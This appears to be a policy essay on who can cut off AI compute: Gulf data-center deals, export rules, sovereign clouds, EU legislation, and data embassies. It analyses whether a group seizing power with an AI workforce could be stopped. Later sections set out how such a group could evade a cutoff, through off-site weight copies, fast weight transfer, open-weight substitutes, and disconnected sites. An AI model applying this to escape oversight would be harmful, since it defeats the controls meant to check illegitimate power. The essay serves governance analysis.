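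A state can also take legal control of a company and still fail to control its operations. In September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and a court suspended the chief executive. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, and managers there told staff they could ignore the Dutch headquarters. Carmakers ran short of simple chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A host that nationalised the local branch of a cloud company could face the reverse problem, because the branch would still depend on systems controlled by the foreign headquarters and on staff loyal to it.

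### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled it as a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that officials now expect to spread much of it over several sites. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts due to start in 2026.

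G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. Tahnoun is also the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of the president and the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. A landlord and a host state can usually act as separate checks on a tenant, and each may protect the tenant from the other. In Abu Dhabi, one family controls both the state and G42, the landlord.

G42 is to build Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a page on the president's website. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 is paying for the buildings. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only US hyperscalers and approved cloud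 providers may use the campus's compute, and the US and UAE governments are to strengthen checks on customers.

It is less clear who owns the chips. According to early reports, G42 would get a fifth of the chips that the United States would let the country import each year, and American operators would get the rest. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that Washington might worry about a single national project accumulating all the chips on the campus, especially if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented parts of it. G42 has wanted to own chips from the start. In October 2025, after Washington had reportedly left G42 out of the first approvals, a company spokesperson said in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that it could safely house and own the most advanced chips. G42 received approval that November,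 and its chief executive said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts into service. That suggests G42 owns at least some of the chips in Stargate UAE.

The Emirati state may also be a major user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the completed cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Agencies that came to rely on those models would need OpenAI's continued cooperation, even though the machines are in the UAE.

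The US government obtained several security commitments in return for access. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement covering cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, with both governments closely involved. G42 had removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the common operating picture, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes as giving American partners a real-time view of US-designed AI chips in the country, with cryptographic tracking of the chips' work. In April 2026, the State Department tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance",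 according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

These terms address the risk of Chinese companies or spies using the machines, but do much less about misuse by the UAE's own rulers. A system that checks whether users are authorised would not flag an Emirati ministry, which is authorised whatever it is doing. The host could also disconnect the monitoring, though that would alert Washington within moments.

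### The July 2026 rule

The United States loosened its controls on the UAE on 10 July 2026, after the country had supported it in the war with Iran. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), most buyers in the country still need a licence for advanced chips, but the exceptions cover nearly everyone who matters:

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Expiry date |
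|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and everyone else | No, unless the Commerce Department approves them | Not applicable |

G42 and Core42 can keep their status by becoming US companies before the deadline or by reapplying for approval. The commerce secretary decides on reapplications within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW reports that the company already had American investors, including Microsoft. An American majority owner would give Washington a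 stronger legal claim on the landlord as well as the operators, but Abu Dhabi's police would still take orders from the ruling family.

Just Security criticized the rule in July, writing that Emirati companies could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and that Washington had received no visible new security commitments in return. This overstates G42's freedom, since its permission lasts nine months and the rule keeps other restrictions on forbidden users and uses. Just Security also warned that limits on Chinese customers' remote access had disappeared along with the licences that contained them, but the November 2026 rule has since restored a similar limit.

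The criticism is stronger for the government's own agencies. The armed forces of the UAE can buy advanced accelerators without a licence, an expiry date or an American operator. If they build their own cluster, only Emirati officials and the engineers they hire could refuse to run it. Washington could still repeal the exemption, but that would stop only future shipments.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

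Saudi Arabia's plans are similar in size but further from completion. Its national AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and received approval in November 2025 for the same number of chips as G42. Humain was still planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in September 2026, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. The chips approved in 2025 would fill about 100 megawatts, less than 2% of that target.

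Qatar entered later, mainly as an investor. In December 2025, Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and elsewhere. The July rule did not extend to Qatar or Saudi Arabia, so Washington can still refuse or delay each shipment to them. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and others to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

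### Who gains leverage from the Gulf deals

Some people think the United States has more leverage than the host state because it supplies the chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can provide high-end chips at scale, so it can demand concessions for continued access. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that the deals will make the region more reliant on American hardware and software, provided that Washington enforces tight security terms. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, supports the Gulf projects on the condition that the most advanced training stays in the United States and its closest allies, and that safeguards keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

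Others expect host states to gain power as the AI hardware arrives. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* suggests that compute could put Gulf states at the forefront of US AI policy, much as oil once made them central to American foreign policy. According to Just Security's 2025 analysis, hosts that lost patience could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. Its 2026 article adds that the July rule will increase the UAE's influence over AI policy in Washington.

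A Gulf ruler who expropriated a data center would get something much less lasting than his predecessors got when they took over foreign companies' oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) describes how those companies used to hold exclusive rights over land in the Middle East, which limited the host governments' control of their own territory. The governments eventually took the oil for themselves. An oil field goes on producing for decades under a new owner, but accelerators wear out and fall behind newer ones. Oil also has to be extracted where it lies, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, while a company can build a data center in many countries.

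However, a host may be able to influence a developer just by threatening to switch off a data center it uses. Unlike taking over the data center, this requires no passwords or engineers. When complete, Stargate UAE would draw 1 gigawatt, a little over half of what all of OpenAI's machines drew at the end of 2025. OpenAI will have grown by then, but a developer that could lose even a tenth of its compute overnight would take the host's wishes seriously. The same dependence would make it reluctant to suspend an Emirati customer for political misuse.

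An American government considering a cutoff would also have to weigh the UAE's financial ties to the United States and to the Trump family. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States and has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun also bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, some months before Washington approved the chips. A State Department official denied that the purchase had influenced the approvals, and according to TNW there has been no finding of improper conduct.

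The two views mostly concern different periods. Washington's control over chips takes effect over years, as installed machines age and the host needs new ones, while the host can use its control over land, electricity and police within hours. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, the host would have the stronger position at its own sites. The large exception is that OpenAI and Oracle could withdraw the models and lock the machines before anyone in Abu Dhabi could stop them.

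### When a host would shelter a power seeker

A host state is most likely to protect a power seeker who is its own ruler or one of the ruler's allies. Because the ruler controls every local means of cutting off the compute, a cutoff would have to come from foreign suppliers and operators, or from officials and technicians inside the country who disobey him.

A host can choose to keep serving a foreign power seeker because it values his rent, shares his aims or hopes for favours once he is in power. But it also has something to lose if Washington finds out. Malaysia, whose data centers depend on American chips, hurried to comply with the November rule. A host in that position would probably stop hosting an outside group if asked, as Sealand's rulers abandoned Lackey's plans when they seemed likely to bring trouble. A host already under US sanctions has less reason to cooperate, but it also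 has fewer advanced chips to offer.

The host state would try to back the winner, as soldiers do in a military coup. It gains by helping the power seeker if it expects him to rule an important country soon, and it can earn gratitude by exposing him if it expects him to fail. It could also keep his secret and charge him more, since he cannot easily move to another data center or complain to a court in the middle of a coup.

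These measures depend on the host state knowing what its tenant is doing. The government sees even less of that than the data center's operator does, so it would usually learn of a plot from a foreign intelligence service, a member of staff or the press.

A data center can also lose its protection when its political patron loses power. After the unrest of January 2022, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, moved against the family and associates of his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev. That March, officials announced the closure of more than a hundred illegal cryptocurrency mining sites and linked some of them to Nazarbayev's brother Bolat. The owners lost their cheap electricity and political protection within about ten weeks of the unrest.

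## Can contracts, sovereign clouds or treaties prevent a cutoff?

Hospitals, ministries and allied governments also rely on computers that others control, and many want protection that does not depend on a patron's goodwill. They have negotiated contracts, bought clouds run by local staff, sought legal immunity for data centers abroad and asked Washington for promises. A customer can lose service because of its provider, the provider's home state or the host state, and most of these protections address only one of the three.

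A contract protects a customer best when the provider itself decides to cut off service. A large customer can bargain for longer notice, time to correct a breach and help moving to another provider. The EU's Data Act lets cloud customers switch providers with at most two months' notice. Chavez thinks enforceable exit rights can reduce the risk of discretionary decisions such as SpaceX's limits on Starlink. But a contract does not bind the US Treasury or the local police. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, but it would have to obey the order during the challenge unless a court quickly suspended it.

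### Four designs for a sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to reduce control by foreign governments or providers. Every US hyperscaler has offered one in Europe since 2020, according to *Tech’s ‘Sovereignty Washing’ in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South* (Sukumar, 2025). The early versions focused mainly on privacy and kept customers' data in the region. After President Trump returned to office, the companies changed them to address the fear of a cutoff. Critics call this "sovereignty washing" because the providers are still American and must obey American law.

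A sovereign cloud's design determines how much of it would keep working if the provider withdrew. No hyperscaler appears to have withdrawn from one, so the table gives estimates based on how such systems generally work.

| Design | Within hours of withdrawal | Over the following months |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff and separate governance | Everything stops if local managers obey the parent company; little stops if they refuse | Security fixes end and spare parts run short |
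| Keys held by the customer | Everything stops, though the provider cannot read the stored data | The customer can recover only if it has copies elsewhere |
| Copy of the provider's code kept abroad | Everything stops | Partners may rebuild some services on other machines |
| Fully disconnected installation | Nothing stops | Software goes without fixes and broken parts without replacements |

Amazon has gone furthest with the first design. EU residents run its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, and EU citizens will gradually take over. Amazon also promised separate European versions of the systems that let computers find each other by name and confirm each other's identity. Without them, programs in a cloud cut off from the United States might no longer be able to connect, even if the machines still worked.

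The weak point is that Amazon's American parent company owns the German companies that run the service, and under German law the owner of such a company can generally dismiss its managing directors at any time. If the US government ordered a cutoff, the German managers could refuse for a few days, perhaps long enough for a German court or ministry to step in. The design therefore gives the host state a chance to block a cutoff ordered by the home state, but it doesn't protect customers if the host state wants the service stopped.

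Encryption keys held by the customer help keep data secret, but they do much less to keep a service running, since the provider can still switch off the machines. Chavez adds that encryption alone does not protect data while a service is processing it. Customer-held keys also make misuse harder to find, because investigators who obtain the encrypted files cannot read them.

Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if someone forced the company to stop service. The code would be of little use on the first day, because the partners would need spare machines, engineers who understood millions of lines of someone else's software, and a way to build and distribute new versions. The US government might also dispute their right to use it, arguing that export controls cover American code wherever it is stored. The copy makes a permanent loss of service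 less likely but would not prevent a long interruption.

A disconnected installation gives much stronger protection. Google's version, announced in May 2025, needs no connection to Google or the public internet, and the company says it can "remain disconnected in perpetuity". Neither Google nor the US government could turn it off remotely. If the customer had model weights on the site, it could keep running the model until too many accelerators failed, which would take years at the failure rates Meta has reported. Chavez writes that the providers' measures can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give partners grounds to challenge it, but that none can stop it. That is right about the law, since Google would have to stop supporting the site, but a disconnected site would keep working. Only the customer's staff and the host state could shut it down quickly, because they could reach the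 building.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would write some of these protections into public purchasing rules. The proposal is partly a response to Europe's dependence on foreign providers. EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%. The Commission worries that foreign laws could force these providers to hand over data, and that decisions made abroad could interrupt service.

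The act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four assurance levels. The table gives the criteria for each level, from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each, which Propp reports in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Main requirements, each added to those above | Share of contracts |
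|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a company in the EU and normally keeps its machines and customers' data there | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff work in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must show that no foreign state can interrupt the service, reach the data or make it apply foreign sanctions | About 20% |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control of the provider, with an exception for approved countries | Under 10% |
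| 4 | No foreign control over the development and maintenance of the software; no exception for approved countries | About 1% |

From level 2 up, providers must block remote features in software that could seriously disrupt the service. At levels 2 and 3, they also need a plan for replacing important foreign software if the vendor fails or its government imposes restrictions.

It is unclear whether an American provider could reach level 2. Propp thinks the requirements deliberately put American companies in a difficult position, because US law can require them to produce data and apply sanctions. Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that level 2 would still leave room for the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds. The outcome would depend largely on the auditors. Amazon might pass if they accepted separate governance as proof that Washington could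 not interrupt a service, but a strict auditor would ask what happens when the parent company receives an order.

The act also has exceptions. The Commission could approve foreign countries whose companies may compete at level 3. But Propp notes that a country would not qualify if it used sanctions to force providers to interrupt services, which seems to rule out the United States. A broader exception lets public bodies choose a provider below the required level when no adequate alternative exists. France used similar reasoning in 2023, when its data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the national Health Data Hub. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider.

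None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree. Members of the Parliament presented their own report on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal. Governments and regulated industries have already begun to consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which cited Reuters.

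### Would European ownership help?

Chavez objects that changing the owner leaves most of the dependence in place. A European cloud may run on American chips, software, models and updates, and the US government can withhold any of them. He thinks Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return while falling behind in AI. The act's text supports part of his case, because it excludes hardware from the assessment, so a service that runs on Nvidia accelerators could qualify for level 4.

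Warso and Irion also criticise the exclusion of hardware, but conclude that the rules should be stricter. They want the act to cover critical hardware, make the use of several vendors the default and favour open-source software. The Commission intends the act to work with a revised Chips Act, which is meant to strengthen Europe's supply of semiconductors.

A better argument for European ownership is that it would slow a cutoff. An order to an American company can stop a service within hours, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. If a European company owned the machines and controlled its own software, Washington would have to wait for chips to fail and software to become outdated, giving Europe months or years to negotiate or find substitutes. Europe would still have the dependence Chavez describes, but Washington could make much less use of it in a crisis.

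A European owner may also give in to American pressure. SWIFT did so over Iran in 2018, even though the EU had activated a law meant to protect European companies from American sanctions. Propp judges that the law has not been notably effective, and notes that OVHcloud, a large French provider, has acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act. Any provider with American customers or dollar loans faces the same pressure.

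### Data embassies

European ownership does not protect a customer from the government of the country where the machines are located. A data embassy is meant to provide that protection. It is a data center, or part of one, to which the host state grants legal immunity similar to a diplomatic mission's.

Estonia signed the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 so that copies of essential government records, such as its population and land registers, would survive a cyberattack or an invasion. Estonia's servers are in a data center owned by the Luxembourg government, but Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected area without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg's courts may not order the servers searched or seized. Because Estonia owns the servers, it does not have to rely on a commercial cloud provider there, but it still needs Luxembourg to supply electricity and network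 connections.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, proposed in April 2025, is much broader. It would let foreign governments have data centers in the kingdom for their own use, with immunities set out in an agreement between the two states. Companies could also run data centers there under a foreign state's law, and Saudi providers could apply a chosen foreign state's law to a customer's data. The draft is meant to attract customers who do not want Saudi courts or police to have power over their data.

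Immunity of this kind is a promise by the host state. Luxembourg would face consequences from its courts and EU partners if it broke that promise. Saudi Arabia's king can change a law by decree, and no court in the kingdom could easily stop him. Immunity also doesn't restrain the provider's home state, so an American company running a Saudi hub would still have to obey a US order.

Diplomatic immunity can also protect wrongdoers. In April 1984, someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired at protesters and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. The police surrounded the building for eleven days but did not enter. Britain broke off relations with Libya, and the people inside flew home. A host that discovered a coup plot running in a data embassy could similarly end the agreement, or breach it by cutting off the electricity, but it could not seize the evidence without violating the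 immunity.

### American promises

The UAE has sought protection against a cutoff from the United States, which controls its supply of chips. In spring 2026, American officials called their promise of continued access "ironclad", though it depends on the UAE's security compliance. Chavez describes it as a supply assurance to a favoured buyer. It has no basis in statute, and it does not rule out cutting off cloud services or models. It also does not stop OpenAI or Oracle from withdrawing on their own.

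Chavez points out that the government's power to cut off service outlasts its promises of restraint. The sanctions and export control laws remain in force until Congress repeals them, while a president can drop a predecessor's promise in a day. He suggests starting with the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales abroad. Each deal would contain limits that bind both the government and the companies, and Congress would later turn the successful terms into law. Until then, he expects a public promise to restrain Washington somewhat, because breaking it without a good reason would damage other countries' trust.

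A treaty would be harder to abandon than an executive promise, but a government could still break or leave it. Congress can override a treaty in US law with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Trade agreements also commonly let each government set aside its obligations for national security, the reason it would most likely give for a cutoff.

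The United States has made a firmer commitment with GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to do so. A later president could not reverse that decision by order alone, because the satellites would lack the feature. The equivalent for AI would be a disconnected data center, which the United States could not switch off even for a very good reason.

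### Chavez's proposed limits on cutoffs

Chavez does not want the United States to give up its power over allies' computing. He proposes rules for using it, which would apply only to allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments:

- The government could cut off a partner only on stated grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or similarly damaging conduct.
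- It would normally give notice, name the legal authority it was using and allow the partner to fix the problem.
- A faster track would exist for narrowly defined emergencies.
- It would try milder steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover, and essential services such as health care would continue even during a full cutoff.

If the government were worried about a whole model or service, it would have to choose the narrowest restriction that addressed the concern. That rule would have prohibited an order as broad as the one in June, unless officials could show that nothing narrower would work.

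Seizing power illegally is not among the stated grounds. Officials might call it prohibited military use or similarly damaging conduct, but a head of government who replaced judges and civil servants with loyal AI systems might never use the army. He could also claim that his ministries were essential services. Notice would give him time to prepare for the cutoff.

### Protecting a hospital without protecting a plot

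Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Any measure that achieved this would protect those systems from an arbitrary American order, but it would also stop anyone abroad from switching them off after an illegitimate ruler took control of them. The EU's act would give its strongest protection to defence and other highly sensitive work, the computing that someone seizing a state would most want to keep running.

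An emergency exception could keep allies safe in normal times and still let outsiders act against a coup. It would depend on someone deciding that a coup is under way, which governments often avoid doing. US law has long barred most aid to a government after the military overthrows an elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration avoided triggering the ban by deciding that it did not have to say whether a coup had taken place. After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, the US government took eleven weeks to declare it a coup. Egypt and Niger were both useful security partners, as are many of the countries now receiving American chips.

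A group of states may sometimes decide faster. The African Union suspended Gabon the day after its army seized power in August 2023, but soldiers had announced that coup on television. An elected leader who takes control gradually gives outsiders no obvious day to declare an emergency. Letting one foreign government decide is also dangerous, because it might be helping the leader or might invent an emergency to punish an opponent. The dispute over the June order shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a security claim within hours.

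Limiting the protection to particular services would help more. A hospital needs a fairly predictable amount of computing, and that amount is tiny compared with what an AI workforce would use to run a state. An agreement could guarantee the hospital's share on separate accounts and let the provider slow or stop everything else in an emergency. This would work only if officials had separated the systems beforehand and outside auditors, rather than the ruler, decided which services were essential. The provider would also need to keep control of the machines. If the ruler had moved his AI to a disconnected site, outsiders would have no way to stop it, even though the agreement legally allowed them to.

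## How quickly can a group that is cut off resume elsewhere?

A cutoff may not last long if the group can start again on someone else's machines. A model's weights are a large file that can be copied to another country in minutes, but replacing the accelerators that ran it takes much longer because most of the world's supply is already in use. A group that kept a spare copy of its model could be working again within days, but probably with a much smaller AI workforce.

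### Moving a model and finding room for it

Take a model with a trillion parameters, as the individual weights are called. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could download in 2025, was about that size. If each parameter takes up one byte, the whole file is one terabyte, small enough for a pocket-sized disk. A network link carrying 10 gigabits a second would move it in about 13 minutes:

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

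The transfer would take a little over two hours on a link one tenth as fast. So officials can't count on a model being too big to move. They would have to reach every copy, or act before the group made a second one.

Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least thirteen of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so in practice one copy takes about sixteen chips, or two eight-chip servers. A group with 10,000 H100s can run about 625 copies. If it loses them and finds 1,000 elsewhere, it can run about 62.

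If each copy of the model handles 50 tasks at once, which is only an assumption, the group's capacity would fall from about 31,000 simultaneous tasks to 3,100. The group could recover some of the loss by storing each parameter in half a byte, so that a copy fits on eight chips, but the model's answers would get somewhat worse. Total work would also rise proportionally less than the number of copies, because the chips would be no faster.

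How much this matters depends on the group's plan. Sixty copies might be enough to advise a ruler and draft his orders, but they could not replace a civil service.

### What a group needs in order to restart

The group must first have a copy of its model's weights outside the site it lost. A second copy in the same cloud account doesn't help if the provider closes the account. AI companies have a reason to keep few copies, because each one adds to the risk of theft. A company that protects its weights well against theft may therefore recover more slowly from a cutoff.

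Besides the model, the group needs recent backups of everything its AI workforce has built up, including instructions, files, records of unfinished tasks, and passwords for outside systems such as banks and messaging services. A group that restored the model with month-old records would have to work out what its systems had done since.

The software must then run on whatever chips the group can find. Any accelerator can do the arithmetic a model needs, but the code that does it efficiently differs between Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Free programs run common model designs on several of these, so a group using a well-known downloadable model might switch within days. A company with its own unusual design could need weeks or months to rewrite and test its code, although AI coding tools have probably shortened that work.

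Even experienced staff can easily make mistakes. Anthropic, which runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, disclosed in September 2025 that software faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault, on Google's chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. A group that had moved in a hurry might not notice subtler errors until it had acted on them.

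### How scarce large clusters are

Finally, the group needs spare accelerators and a provider willing to rent them. At the late November 2026 price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a thousand would cost about $173,000 a day and ten thousand about $1.7 million. A group trying to take over a country could probably afford that for a few weeks.

Finding available compute is the harder problem. The rental price of a B300 had risen by 58% in a year, even as manufacturers delivered huge numbers of new chips. Justin Copie, who runs a company that helps customers use AWS, said in September that people do not realise how scarce AI inference capacity is (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). His business benefits from that message, but the rise in prices supports his claim. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and Copie expects the returns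 to take two to four years.

Even a very rich company cannot build a replacement data center quickly. In 2024, xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, took 122 days to get 100,000 Nvidia GPUs working in Memphis. That was unusually fast, and the company already had an empty factory building to put them in.

How quickly a group can resume therefore depends heavily on how much compute it lost. A thousand H100s are about 0.006% of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, and many providers could supply that many. Anthropic used about 7% of the same total at the end of 2025, and nobody keeps that much idle. Large blocks sometimes come onto the market without warning, as in Southeast Asia after the November rule, but those operators were looking for American buyers they could safely serve.

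The times below are rough estimates. They assume that the group has its weights and backups where it needs them, and that some provider will accept it as a customer.

| What the group has to replace | Time to resume |
|---|---|
| An account with a model service | Hours to days |
| 1,000 accelerators for inference | Days to weeks |
| 10,000 accelerators for inference | Weeks to months |
| A linked cluster for a large training run | Months |
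| Hundreds of thousands of accelerators | A year or more |

It is optimistic to assume that a group that is cut off will find a willing provider. Parler was offline for about five weeks, even though hosting a social network is less demanding than supplying AI compute.

### Groups that never had the weights

A group that pays for a model service has no weights to move. It can open an account with a rival company, but that company may refuse it too, particularly if a government has asked it to. The group can instead run a downloadable model on rented chips, or use one through the many smaller companies that host such models. Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

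Downloadable models have become a good substitute for closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores, and the gap is wider in some skills a plotter might want. In October, Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity work.

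Few plans would fail because the group had to use a model three months older than the best one. The group would lose more from having to redo work specific to its old model, such as writing instructions for it and testing where it could be trusted. A leader who relied on AI systems trained to obey only him would have a worse problem, because a downloaded replacement would not have that training. He would need engineers, data and time to repeat it.

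Closing an account with a model service therefore disrupts a prepared group for days and sets it back by a few months of AI progress. It does more damage to a group that has not arranged access to other accelerators and has no engineers who know how to run a model themselves.

### Training runs and running models

An interrupted training run is harder to restart than an interrupted model service. The group has to move the full state of the run, including the running averages that guide each adjustment to the weights. This state commonly takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model, and would take about three hours to send over the 10-gigabit link. If the training text is 30 trillion word fragments at four bytes each, sending it would add 120 terabytes and a little over a day.

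Those delays are minor compared with the time needed to find a new cluster. Chips used for training must work in lockstep, so a few hundred servers scattered across different sites would not be enough. With a tenth of its former chips, a group that had 60 days of training left would need at least 600. An inference service with the same loss would still have a tenth of its output, which the group could reserve for its most important work.

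A power seeker would need training while he builds the systems he plans to use, and inference when he acts. Interrupting training might delay him by months, which gives investigators time to work. If officials wait until he begins to act, they have to stop models that are already running and keep them stopped, while he needs to recover only a small part of his capacity.

### Amazon's customers after the drone strikes

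The largest recent test of moving computing work elsewhere was an unintended result of war. On 1 March 2026, Iran began attacking Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Drones struck two facilities in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers meant to back each other up. After the first strike, AWS said that customers who ran their systems in several zones were largely unaffected (Cyber Security News, 2026). Then a second of the three UAE zones failed. The usual recovery plans did not work with two zones down at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe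 (404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*).

Some companies resumed service within days of the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Dubai, moved its systems overnight, according to daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*. It was back in service two days after the first strike, its co-founder confirmed in IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026). The delivery company Talabat, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa also recovered that week. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* listed Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre as still down. EnterpriseAM had moved its website and replaced missing data by hand from copies on its own computers.

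Banks faced a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, because Gulf states usually require them to keep customers' data in the country. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UAE's central bank had to give banks there short-term permission to use foreign data centers.

Whisper Security's *AWS Middle East Infrastructure Disruption* (2026) reports a scan of 30,910 affected internet domains on 3 March. It counted 54% of them as working, but about 2,100 of those returned only error messages. If these are not counted as working, the share falls to 47%. The scan found that 8,301 domains had moved to new addresses, and more than a fifth of these still did not respond. Of the domains that moved, 91% stayed with Amazon and 83% stayed in Bahrain or the UAE. The scan tested only whether a site responded, so it does not measure how many owners had recovered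 their data.

Staying nearby turned out to be risky. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by a company that runs databases on Amazon's machines, records how customers lost the ability to leave Bahrain. On 2 March, MongoDB expected customers' databases and backups there to keep working. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption on 24 March. Two days later, MongoDB's customers could no longer modify their systems in Bahrain, and by 1 April they could not move or restore them. Customers had about three weeks to get out. MongoDB expected customers already running in other regions to notice little or nothing.

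In a message reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), AWS acknowledged that its backup services, which customers trying to leave would normally use, were not working properly. AWS also warned of longer waits for some types of machine in the surviving part of the UAE region, because so many customers were moving there.

The damaged sites took far longer to recover than AWS first expected. It predicted a delay of several hours, then at least a day, and on 30 April several months, with 37 services in the UAE still disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. AWS says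 most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, but it has published no figures.

These customers had advantages that a power seeker would lack. Amazon wanted them to move, helped them and stopped charging them for the damaged regions. If Amazon had cut off a group on purpose, it would have closed the group's account in every region. Most of the affected businesses also ran ordinary websites, apps and databases on standard processors, which Amazon has in large numbers worldwide. A sizeable AI workforce would have needed accelerators and would have had to wait for them.

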